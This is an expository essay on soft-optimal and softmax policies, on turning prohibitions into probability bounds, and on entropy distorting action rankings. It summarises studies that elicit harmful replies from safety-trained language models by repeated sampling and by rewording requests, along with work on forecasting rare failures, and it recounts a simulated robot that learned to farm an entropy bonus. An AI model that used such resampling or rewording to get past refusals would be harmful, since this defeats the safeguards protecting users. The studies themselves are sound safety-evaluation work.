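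With an even default, an agent that values having options and one that limits its precision behave identically in a single decision, but they can differ over several steps. In the earlier example of three equally good paths, a soft-optimal traveller takes each path a third of the time. A traveller penalized only for departing from an even choice at each junction has no reason to prefer the fork, so they take the path without a fork half the time.

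Braun and colleagues conclude that real systems cannot be perfectly rational, because fixing a continuous quantity exactly would take infinite work. With finitely many options, certainty takes only finite work. In one of their examples, a particle is equally likely to start in either of two wells, and confining it to one for certain takes τ log 2 of work. Similarly, a robot with an even default over three routes could exclude the one through the flower bed and split its trips evenly between the other two for an information penalty of only 0.41τ. But the penalty's slope is infinite at zero probability, so excluding a route completely is never worthwhile for the robot. On this account, the robot tolerates a small rate of bad choices that it would eliminate if precision carried no penalty.

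### An observer's uncertainty

Ziebart and colleagues derived their model of behaviour from an inference problem. An observer knows some averages of an agent's behaviour, such as how many miles a driver covers on each type of road, and many policies fit those averages. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of these policies, because any other would assume a preference for which the averages give no evidence. The resulting policy has the softmax form, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the averages the observer wants to match.

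Suppose an observer knows the value of each of the delivery robot's routes and that the robot averages 9.71 per trip. The maximum-entropy estimate of how often the robot takes each route is the softmax mixture at temperature 1, which gives the flower bed 0.5%. But a robot that takes the road on 71% of trips and the detour on 29% also averages 9.71, and it never crosses the flower bed. The 0.5% here means that the observer can't rule out the robot crossing the flower bed.

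The model's small positive probability of crossing the flower bed falls to zero if the observer also counts crossings and requires the model to match an average of zero. No finite reward weight can produce that result, so the fitted penalty grows without limit.

### Exploration during training

A learning agent takes some actions to find out what they are worth. Under this account, the robot crosses the flower bed as an experiment, and it has no reason to repeat the experiment once it knows the result. Softmax fits this purpose imperfectly, because at a fixed temperature the robot keeps crossing at the same rate even when it is certain the route is worth 5.

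Pitis compares softmax with other exploration rules. One, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the one that looks best. If the robot picks at random on 3% of trips, it takes the detour on 1% and the flower bed on 1%, and these rates stay the same even if crossing the flower bed is worth −1,000. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It can stop trying an action altogether, because it never picks one whose highest plausible value is below another's lowest.

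A designer who wants randomness only for learning can reduce it afterwards by lowering the temperature. Pitis proves that, with ordinary discounting, this never decreases a soft-optimal agent's expected reward. Some designers remove the randomness entirely by deploying the mode of the policy.

### Options that nobody chooses

Economists have debated full support under the name "positivity", the assumption that every available option has some chance of being chosen. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce adopted it in his 1959 model of random choice. The multinomial logit model, which McFadden developed in the 1970s and economists now use widely, has the same property.

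One practical defence of giving every option a positive probability is that no finite set of observations can distinguish zero from a small enough probability. McFadden's survey defends the logit formula on other grounds: it is easy to compute and consistent with sampling from a population in which each person maximizes their own utility. Neither argument shows that any particular person would sometimes choose every option. In a population, every option has a positive probability as long as each is somebody's favourite.

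Horan challenges positivity in *Extended Luce Rules*, observing that records of consumer purchases, regional homicide rates and international trade almost always include options that were never chosen, and that more detailed data contain more of them. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* drops positivity because researchers cannot guarantee that every option on a menu will be chosen.

Luce had already offered a remedy. Horan draws attention to the theorem that follows the classical model in Luce's book. If a person never picks x in a straight choice between x and y, removing x from any menu that contains y leaves the other probabilities unchanged. More recent models, the extended Luce rules, divide the decision into two stages. The person first discards some of the menu S and keeps a subset Γ(S), then chooses from that subset with probabilities proportional to positive weights v:

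p(x, S) = v(x) / Σ_{y ∈ Γ(S)} v(y) if x is in Γ(S), and 0 otherwise

With v(x) = exp(Q(x)/τ), this is softmax over the options that survive the first stage.

Horan gives two explanations for the zeros. People may save effort by ignoring options that are unlikely to turn out best, in which case the zero reflects how they choose. Or these options may have positive probabilities, but the sample is too small to catch such rare choices. Luce also mentioned this second possibility.

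Even when an action has a probability of exactly zero, it need not be forbidden. In Luce's classical model, an option that a person never chooses when x is available must have probability zero on every menu. *General Luce model* (Echenique and Saito, 2019) relaxes this, so that x dominates such an option but the person may still choose it when x is absent. A robot of this kind might never cross the flower bed while the road is open, then cross it regularly once the road closes.

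### An unthinkable act and an expensive one

Suppose two couriers have never opened a customer's letters. One never even considers it, and no payment would change that, while the other would do it for enough money.

The softmax formula with finite values describes only the courier with a price, because a large enough payment can offset any finite value. If someone pays the delivery robot to cross the flower bed, crossing becomes more likely than not once the payment exceeds 5.3, and a payment of 10 raises its probability to 99%. If crossing is worth −1,000, the required payment is about 1,010. In the theory of Braun and colleagues, utility is τ times the logarithm of probability, so an act with probability zero would need a utility of minus infinity, but their axioms allow only real numbers. Modeling the courier who cannot be bought requires removing the act from his menu, as the first stage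 of an extended Luce rule does.

If the formula describes an agent that values choice, a low-probability action is a permitted option that ranks low, and the agent would give up a little reward to keep it. Calling the low probability a weak prohibition is therefore misleading. By contrast, a courier who finds it unthinkable to open his employer's letters would lose nothing if his employer sealed them so well that he could not.

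The phrase is also wrong when the probability expresses an observer's uncertainty. Both couriers have the same spotless record, so an observer who knew only this would give them the same small probability of opening a letter, even though one of them follows an absolute rule against it. Increasing offers of money would reveal the difference. The model would predict that both eventually accept, but the courier with the rule would keep refusing.

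Under the exploration account, the agent is allowed to try the act during training, but that permission may end when training does. If the final policy never takes the act, the prohibition is absolute from then on, although any harm done during training remains. The agent still differs from the courier who finds the act unthinkable, because that courier would not open even one letter to learn what it was like.

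"Weak prohibition" does fit an agent that makes errors or lacks the resources for perfect precision. Its standard is to take the best action, and the probability measures how often it falls short. It meets this standard more often when the stakes are higher, though the standard rules out a harmless detour as well as the flower bed. The phrase doesn't fit if the noise represents real changes in what the agent wants, because the agent is then not falling short. It also doesn't fit every accident. The courier who finds opening someone else's letter unthinkable might still open one because he mistook it for his own. Offering him money would not make him do so more often, but the softmax formula implies that it would.

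## How a prohibition becomes a probability bound

Assigning a low but finite value to crossing the flower bed can make a soft-optimal robot cross rarely, but it cannot rule out crossing. The softmax formula shows how far the value of crossing must fall below that of the alternatives to limit crossings to a given rate, such as one trip in a thousand or one in a million.

### The gap needed for a given bound

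The softmax formula for a soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( ( Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s) ) / τ )

V_soft(s) is at least as large as the highest Q_soft in the state, because the sum inside its logarithm includes the best action's term. Let Δ be the soft gap, meaning the highest Q_soft in the state minus Q_soft(s,a). Putting the highest Q_soft in place of V_soft can only raise the right-hand side, so

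π(a|s) ≤ exp( −Δ/τ )

To keep the action's probability at or below some number ε, it is therefore enough that

Δ ≥ τ log(1/ε)

where log is the natural logarithm, as before. The number ε is the probability bound that takes the place of the prohibition. Making it ten times stricter adds 2.3τ to the gap needed.

| Bound ε | Gap needed | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 1 | At τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6τ | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
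| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9τ | 3.5 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8τ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7τ | 10.4 | 20.7 | 41.4 |

The flower bed is worth 5 less than the road. With that gap fixed, the robot's behaviour depends heavily on the temperature.

| Temperature τ | Bound exp(−5/τ) | Actual probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.000040 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |
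| 2 | 0.082 | 0.049 |

A fourfold rise in temperature increases the robot's crossings from one in 25,000 trips to about one in 20. The bound is always somewhat higher than the actual probability because the derivation keeps only the road's term in the sum. With n actions, the bound is at most n times the actual probability, so an exact calculation could reduce the gap needed by no more than τ log n, which is 1.1τ for the robot.

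The soft and ordinary gaps are equal for the robot's single decision, but they can differ in longer tasks, where a guarantee about a soft-optimal agent has to use the soft gap. For an agent that makes Boltzmann choices over ordinary values, the same inequality holds with the ordinary gap.

The probability bound depends exponentially on the gap, so it is sensitive to errors in the gap. If the designer overestimates the gap by 2τ, the true bound is e², or about 7.4, times higher than intended. If the overestimate is 7τ, a bound intended to be one in a million is actually about one in a thousand.

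### Many ways to do the same thing

The inequality covers a single action, but a designer usually wants to prevent an outcome, and several actions may lead to it. If k actions produce the outcome and each has a gap of at least Δ, their total probability is at most k·exp(−Δ/τ). Keeping the total below ε then takes a gap of

Δ ≥ τ log(1/ε) + τ log k

Suppose the robot's software lists 20 slightly different routes across the flower bed, each worth 5, instead of one. At temperature 1, the robot now crosses the bed on 9.0% of trips instead of 0.5%, although no route has changed in value. A hard-optimal robot would still never cross. If the software instead listed 20 lanes on the road and one route across the bed, the soft-optimal robot would cross the bed on only 0.03% of trips. The probability of trampling flowers depends on how finely the designer divides each kind of behaviour into actions.

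Pitis credits this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. In its best-known version, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Softmax keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, whatever the other options are, so each of the three options gets a third. The commuter now takes a bus two-thirds of the time, even though the blue bus offers nothing new. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among 11 replies of equal value, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9%.

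McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, corrects for such duplicates by grouping similar actions into nests. The agent first picks a nest and then an action within it. Each nest N_j has its own temperature τ_j, which sets the value of the nest as a whole:

W_j = τ_j log Σ_{a ∈ N_j} exp( Q(a)/τ_j )

The agent picks nest j with probability proportional to exp(W_j/τ), where W_j is the nest's value, and then an action within it with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ_j). If every τ_j equals τ, the result is ordinary softmax. If τ_j is lower, k equally good variants add only τ_j log k to the value of their nest, instead of τ log k. With the ten paraphrases in one nest, their combined share falls from 91% to 76% when τ_j is half of τ, and to 56% when it is a tenth. As τ_j goes to zero, the share approaches 50%, an even split with the distinct reply. A nest temperature of 0.1 would cut the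 robot's crossings on its 20 lines from 9.0% to 0.7% of trips.

The remedy requires the designer to know in advance which actions belong together. This may be easy for a robot's routes, but it can be harder for sentences, because two sentences with almost the same words can have opposite meanings. Pitis knows of no work that applies nested logit to training language models on human feedback.

Discounting the variants may also be wrong in some cases. If small probabilities represent mistakes, an agent with 20 separate ways to slip may slip more often than an agent with one, in which case the plain softmax count is right. The count is wrong when a single mistake covers all the variants. If a robot's camera makes the flower bed look paved, the robot misjudges all 20 lines across it at once, and listing more lines doesn't make it more likely to go wrong.

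For language models, the number of variants can be very large. A statement with two interchangeable words at each of 20 positions has 2²⁰ wordings, or about a million, which adds 13.9τ to the gap needed. A bound of one in a million on each wording therefore puts no useful limit on how often the model makes the statement.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty, which ties the model to a reference policy, removes much of this problem. Treat a whole reply as one action, and let V = τ log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). If every reply in a group A has a value at least D below V, then

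π(A) ≤ π_ref(A) exp( −D/τ )

Dividing a statement into more wordings also divides its reference probability among them, so k no longer appears in the bound. If the reference model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, a D of 4.6τ reduces this to at most 0.01%, and reducing it to at most one in a billion takes a D of 16.1τ. The shortfall D is measured from V, not from the value of the best reply, which the reference model may almost never give.

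### How small probabilities add up

Suppose that an agent makes n independent decisions and has a probability p of taking the forbidden action each time. The chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one violation over a million decisions is 63%, and the expected number of violations, np, is 1. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two quantities as equal for a model with these odds and a million queries a day. They are close only when np is well below 1. When np is 0.01, for example, the chance of at least one violation is 0.995%.

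A designer who wants the total chance to stay below δ can require p to be at most δ/n. This works even if the decisions are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The gap must then satisfy

Δ ≥ τ log(1/δ) + τ log n

and k variants of the forbidden action add a further τ log k.

A bound on a single decision is thus much weaker than the same bound on an episode or a whole deployment. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 50,000 deliveries a year and passes 20 flower beds on each one. A bound of one in a million per flower bed allows about a one in 50,000 chance of a crossing per delivery, and a 63% chance of at least one crossing during the year. The gap needed depends on whether the designer wants to limit the probability per decision, per episode or per deployment.

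| Period covered | Decisions | Gap for a total chance of 1 in 100 | Gap for a total chance of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flower bed | 1 | 4.6τ | 13.8τ |
| One delivery | 20 | 7.6τ | 16.8τ |
| One year of the fleet | 1,000,000 | 18.4τ | 27.6τ |

Because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, a fleet a thousand times larger would need only 6.9τ more. But the designer has to know roughly how many decisions there will be. A person who wants a forbidden answer from a language model can ask the same question repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 63%.

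When failures come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula for independent decisions gives, but the expected number is still np. For example, a software fault might send half the fleet across the flower beds on a single day. A designer may reasonably prefer occasional slips spread over the year, even though they make at least one failure more likely.

### Harmful replies to a fixed question

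A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a softmax converts the model's scores into a probability for each possible next token. If the scores are finite, every reply has a positive probability, however the developer trained the model. This follows from the model's output layer, so it is not evidence that the model is soft-optimal.

Users can also choose the sampling temperature, which is separate from τ, the weight on the penalty during training. At a temperature of 1, tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities. At 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always produces the most probable next token.

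Angell and colleagues gave each of 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. They used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safety training). Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a separate model judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
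|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these models would have looked almost perfectly safe if they had been tested with one greedy reply per request. The larger figures may be too high, though, because the judge can mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. If it mislabelled one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests by error alone. The judge is probably more accurate than this, since with an error rate above about one in 50,000 it would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests it flagged for Olmo-3-7B. If it is equally accurate on the other models' replies, most of the harmful replies it found from the two Llama models and Qwen are real. All five models are small and answered single questions without extended reasoning, so the percentages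 do not carry over to the strongest current systems.

Ten thousand samples are also too few to measure very small probabilities. A request with no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts could still have a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues estimated lower rates with importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. On average, the weights correct exactly for the use of a different model. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

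They then had another language model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in ten million chance of giving a harmful answer about the best way to "spread xenophobic attitudes". When the request was for the leading method to "encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, and the original estimate was too low for brute-force sampling to confirm, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

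This result shows where a trained model departs from the exact formula. Under softmax, the rewording would have to shift the value of harmful replies relative to harmless ones by about 15τ to change the odds this much. That is more than the gap behind a one-in-a-million bound, yet the two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a reward that depended on meaning would barely differ between them. Some of the shift may come from the reference model, whose odds the Kullback–Leibler penalty carries over into the trained model. The rest would come from training that stopped short of the best policy, or from a learned reward that responds to wording.

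Training has little direct influence on very rare replies. If a developer samples ten million replies during training, a reply with a probability of one in a billion has a 1% chance of appearing at all. Unless it appears, its reward never enters the updates, and its probability depends on how the network generalizes from other replies. The exact formula, by contrast, assumes that the optimizer has accounted for the value of every action, however rare.

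### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how well a developer can predict rare failures from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability differs between queries, so they calculate the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i.

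The average probability of a harmful reply can be low even when some queries are very risky. Suppose one query in a million has a 50% chance of a harmful reply and all the others have a one-in-a-billion chance. The average is about one in two million, but most of the risk comes from that one query. A limit on the average would miss it, whereas the softmax bound would rule it out if its gap holds in every state.

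Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to reply with a specific harmful sentence. To forecast the worst query in a large deployment, they took the ten highest elicitation probabilities p in a small test and converted each to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, predicts that these scores grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extended that line to make the forecast.

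From 900 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. In a broader test that started from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a wide margin. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. They also found cases where the chance of at least one harmful reply was high even though no single query was likely to produce one, as the accumulation formula predicts.

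Choosing one particular sentence misses other wordings, such as the same instructions in another order. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled complete replies and counted any that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude for the worst query. But all of these tests draw the small and large samples from the same kind of queries, whereas people trying to misuse a model will change their approach as they learn what works.

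### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

Removing the randomness from a model's replies does not eliminate rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models at a sampling temperature of zero, where each input has one output and only the input is random. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of output tokens, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model so that simple sampling would almost always fail to find the chosen token.

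The most successful methods searched for inputs that trigger the token. One of them samples inputs x with probability proportional to p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where p is the original distribution, M(x) is the model's score for the target token and T is a temperature. This is the softmax formula with a reference policy, but with the score replacing the reward. A second type of method fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extends it into the tail. It did worse than searching but better than simple sampling.

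*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same benchmark and found that the search methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Those tokens had all appeared in the large sample, so the zeros were failed searches, and a developer would be wrong to treat them as prohibitions. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches among internal activations instead of inputs, had less overall bias. An older activation method, which tends to overestimate, scored better when they penalized underestimates heavily. Overestimation may be the better kind of error in an audit of catastrophic risks, where a missed danger matters more than a false alarm.

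Both of these studies used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to complete replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce replies above some length, and a tenth of similar long-reply prompts produce replies above a second, higher threshold, the probability of passing both thresholds is one in a hundred. Further steps reach rarer events. Each estimate needed as few as 200 replies. The failures they measured were excessive length and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are much less serious than dangerous instructions. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues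 offer the probabilities as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates for real use.

Developers can test a model in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a procedure in which the new model writes the next reply in anonymized conversations with an earlier model. Counting the bad replies gives an estimate of how often users would see them, which the developer can check after release. The number of conversations limits how rare a failure this can detect. If a million replayed conversations produced no failures, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 failures.

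## How the value of future options changes the ranking of actions

In a single decision, raising the temperature brings the actions' probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so the best action remains the most probable. In a task with several steps, the order can change because soft values include the entropy the agent expects to collect later, and some actions leave more options open than others. An action that an exactly optimal policy would never take can then become the most probable one.

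### Stopping or entering

Suppose an agent has two actions, and there is no discounting. "Stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Enter" gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room with ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The ordinary values of stopping and entering are 1 and 0, so entering has a gap of 1 and a hard-optimal agent never enters.

A soft-optimal agent that enters the room picks evenly among the ten worthless actions and collects an entropy bonus of τ log 10. This bonus, about 2.30τ, is the entire soft value of entering. The soft value of stopping is still 1, because nothing follows it. Entering therefore has the higher soft value once τ passes 1/log 10, or about 0.434. Its probability is

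P(enter) = 10 / ( 10 + exp(1/τ) )

An agent that makes Boltzmann choices over ordinary values ignores the bonus and enters with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)).

| Temperature τ | Soft value of entering | Soft-optimal: enters | Boltzmann over ordinary values: enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.434 | 1.00 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 78.6% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 4.61 | 85.8% | 37.8% |

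The Boltzmann agent enters at most half the time at any temperature, whereas the soft-optimal agent's rate approaches ten in eleven as the temperature rises. At temperature 1, the soft-optimal agent earns 0.21 on average and the Boltzmann agent 0.73. If the randomness is then removed, so that each agent always takes its most probable action, the soft-optimal agent does worse because it always enters and earns nothing, while the Boltzmann agent always stops and earns 1.

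Even if each of the ten actions inside the room gives a reward of −1, entering is still the more probable choice at temperatures above 0.87.

Counting whole courses of action gives the same probabilities. In a deterministic task without discounting, a soft-optimal agent follows each complete course of action with probability proportional to exp(total reward/τ). Ten courses begin by entering and one by stopping. The 20 lines across the flower bed raised the robot's rate of crossing in the same way, but those variants were on its list of routes. Here the variants come one step later, so a designer who checks only the actions available in the first state would miss them. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the case of infinite temperature, where rewards no longer matter. The agent then picks each action in proportion to the number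 of trajectories that begin with it, though the paper's version gives longer trajectories less weight.

The lost reward shrinks quickly at low temperatures. In the stop-or-enter example, it equals the probability of entering, which falls from 0.79 at temperature 1 to 0.063 at 0.2 and 0.0005 at 0.1. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the shift in the optimal policy as an error and analyses the lost reward and the distance to the nearest hard-optimal policy.

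### How far soft values can exceed ordinary ones

Future entropy can raise an action's value only by a limited amount when the number of actions is finite. A soft-optimal agent cannot earn more reward than V∗, and its entropy bonuses add up to at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). It also does at least as well on the soft objective as a hard-optimal policy, whose entropy is never negative. V_soft therefore lies between V∗ and V∗ + τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The value of an action includes only the bonuses that come after it, which start one step later, so

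Q∗(s,a) ≤ Q_soft(s,a) ≤ Q∗(s,a) + γτ log|A| / (1 − γ)

Now take an action with an ordinary gap of Δ. In the worst case, its soft value is at the upper limit and the best action's is at the lower limit. The soft gap is then Δ − γτ log|A|/(1 − γ). Since keeping an action's probability below ε takes a soft gap of τ log(1/ε), an ordinary gap guarantees the bound in every task only if

Δ ≥ τ [ log(1/ε) + γ log|A| / (1 − γ) ]

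The second term can be much larger than the first. With ten actions and a bound of one in a million, the requirement grows as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Gap for the bound alone | Allowance for future entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8τ | 0 | 13.8τ |
| 0.9 | 13.8τ | 20.7τ | 34.5τ |
| 0.99 | 13.8τ | 228τ | 242τ |
| 0.999 | 13.8τ | 2,300τ | 2,314τ |

A task reaches the worst case if the best action ends the episode and the other leads to ten equally good actions at every step, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would prefer the second action even if its ordinary value were 200τ lower. Most tasks are much less extreme, because the allowance matters only when the two actions lead to different amounts of future entropy. If the delivery robot starts the same next delivery whichever route it takes, all three routes gain the same future bonus, so their ranking doesn't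 change.

Painter and colleagues give an example with ten states in a row. In each state the agent can go left, which ends the episode, or right, which moves it to the next state. The reward for going left is 0.9 in the first state, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0 in the tenth. In the tenth state, going right also ends the episode and gives a reward of 0.5. The agent should go left in the first state, because the most it can get after going right is 0.8. But at temperature 1, going right has a soft value of about 2.74, and a soft-optimal agent does it 86% of the time. A planner that backs up soft values therefore recommends the wrong first move, and more search makes this error more likely.

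They prove that such a planner recommends a reward-maximizing action if the temperature is at most Δ_min/(3H log|A|), where H is the number of steps and Δ_min is the smallest nonzero difference between the ordinary values of two actions in any state. For the row of ten states, this limit is 0.0048. Solving the soft Bellman equation shows that the order changes at about 0.139, so the guarantee requires a temperature nearly 30 times lower than necessary. However, a low temperature can cause problems in the original version of the problem, where the final reward is 1 instead of 0.5. The agent should go right all the way, but a planner with a low temperature often fails to explore far enough to find that reward. The two versions are identical until the planner reaches the end, so the right temperature can't be chosen in advance.

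### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

If a Kullback–Leibler penalty with a uniform reference policy replaces the entropy bonus, the room loses its attraction, as the fork did in the three-path example. Entering is then worth exactly 0 at every temperature, and the agent enters at the same rate as the Boltzmann agent in the table.

The penalty can change the ranking in the opposite direction, though. Suppose one of the ten actions in the room pays 2 and the rest still pay 0. A hard-optimal agent now enters, takes that action and earns 2. With an even reference policy, the soft value of entering is

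τ log( 0.1 exp(2/τ) + 0.9 )

At temperature 1 this is 0.49, less than the 1 for stopping, so the agent enters only 38% of the time. Reliably taking the good action would require a policy far from an even choice, and the penalty for that cancels most of the gain. The agent is more likely to enter than to stop only at temperatures below 1/log 9, or about 0.455. A language model trained with such a penalty could likewise learn to avoid a good opening sentence that needs an unusual continuation to succeed.

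### An avoided action that leaves no finite values

In the one-state example from Pitis, full support leaves the soft Bellman equation without a finite solution at high temperatures, and a short calculation shows where this begins. The safe action pays 10 with a discount factor of ½, and the risky one pays −25 with a discount factor of 2, so the soft value V has to satisfy

V = τ log[ exp( (10 + V/2)/τ ) + exp( (−25 + 2V)/τ ) ]

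Dividing the exponential of each side by exp(V/τ) gives

1 = exp( (10 − V/2)/τ ) + exp( (V − 25)/τ )

The two terms on the right are the probabilities of the safe and the risky action. If we square the safe action's probability and multiply by the risky one's, V cancels and the product is always exp(−5/τ). But two probabilities that add up to 1 cannot make this product larger than 4/27, which they reach at two thirds and one third. A finite solution therefore exists only if exp(−5/τ) ≤ 4/27, or

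1/τ ≥ (1/5) log(27/4) ≈ 0.382

Pitis calls this threshold a minimum level of rationality. It corresponds to a temperature of about 2.62. The agent takes the risky action 0.7% of the time at temperature 1, 10% at temperature 2 and a third of the time at the threshold, where it is still the less likely action. The discount factor there averages ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 2 = 1, so future rewards are no longer discounted on average.

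Pitis resolves the problem by restricting the allowed preferences with horizon continuity, an axiom from his earlier work. It requires that the far future eventually stop mattering, whatever policy the agent follows. Together with a technical condition on the range of values that policies can produce, the axiom ensures that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one finite solution at every temperature. The example violates the axiom because always taking the risky action would keep doubling the weight of the future. An individual action may still have a discount factor above 1, as an investment might, provided that the weight of the future shrinks in the long run under every policy.

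The axiom is stronger than a hard-optimal agent needs. In the example, that agent has a finite value because it never takes the risky action, so the consequences of taking it repeatedly don't affect its behaviour. A soft-optimal agent does take the risky action, so the designer has to get those consequences right.

### Agents that avoid finishing

An action that ends an episode also ends the entropy bonuses. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows how this distorts learning. Some learning algorithms add entropy only when they update the choice in the current state, which keeps that choice random. Others, such as soft actor-critic, also count future entropy in their values. Only these give the agent a reason to seek out states where it can act randomly.

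The simplest test is a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 at every step and can finish only by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it right. At a temperature of 0.2, choosing evenly between −1 and 1 earns an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, so the agent gains about 0.09 for every step it delays. Soft actor-critic made hardly any progress in nine training runs. Two modified versions performed well with otherwise identical settings. One leaves entropy out of the values, and the other subtracts the bonus's running average from the bonus so that it averages zero.

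In a second version of the task, the episode never ends, and the agent has to reach the right end and stay there. All three algorithms then learned the best behaviour. This comparison supports Yu and colleagues' explanation well, because the two versions have the same positions and movements and differ only in whether the bonuses can end.

Soft actor-critic also solved the original task when the temperature was adjusted automatically during training, but more slowly. In a harder test, a simulated two-legged robot could earn a reward of up to 300 for walking to a distant goal, and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. After about a million training steps, most episodes began to last the full 1,600 steps allowed. Yu and colleagues found that the robot was doing the splits on the ground, where it collected entropy bonuses without moving forward. It was still struggling to improve at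 two million steps, although the bonus had become very small by then. The splits also protected the robot from the penalty for falling, so the entropy bonus may not have been the only reason for this behavior. But soft actor-critic learned considerably worse than the version with the averaged-out bonus, which faced the same penalty.

The entropy term can also reduce the soft value of continuing, so the agent may finish too early. This can happen with continuous actions, where entropy is −∫ π(a|s) log π(a|s) da and is negative when the density is concentrated on a short enough range. The lower bound derived above for discrete actions, Q_soft ≥ Q∗, then no longer holds.

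### Tasks that need precision

Some states have a high ordinary value only if the agent acts precisely, which leaves little room for entropy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the reward is 1 for numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every number. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary value is 0.99 for the good branch and −0.99 for the bad one. At temperature 1, the bad branch ranks higher, with a soft value of −0.304 compared with −0.603 for the good branch, because the agent can choose freely in the bad state but has to stay within a tenth of the range in the good one.

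An exactly soft-optimal agent would still take the good branch 43% of the time, but soft actor-critic sent almost every episode to the bad ending. Its policy is a single bell-shaped curve, which cannot easily split probability between the two halves, so the policy concentrated on the half with the higher soft value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to take the good branch.

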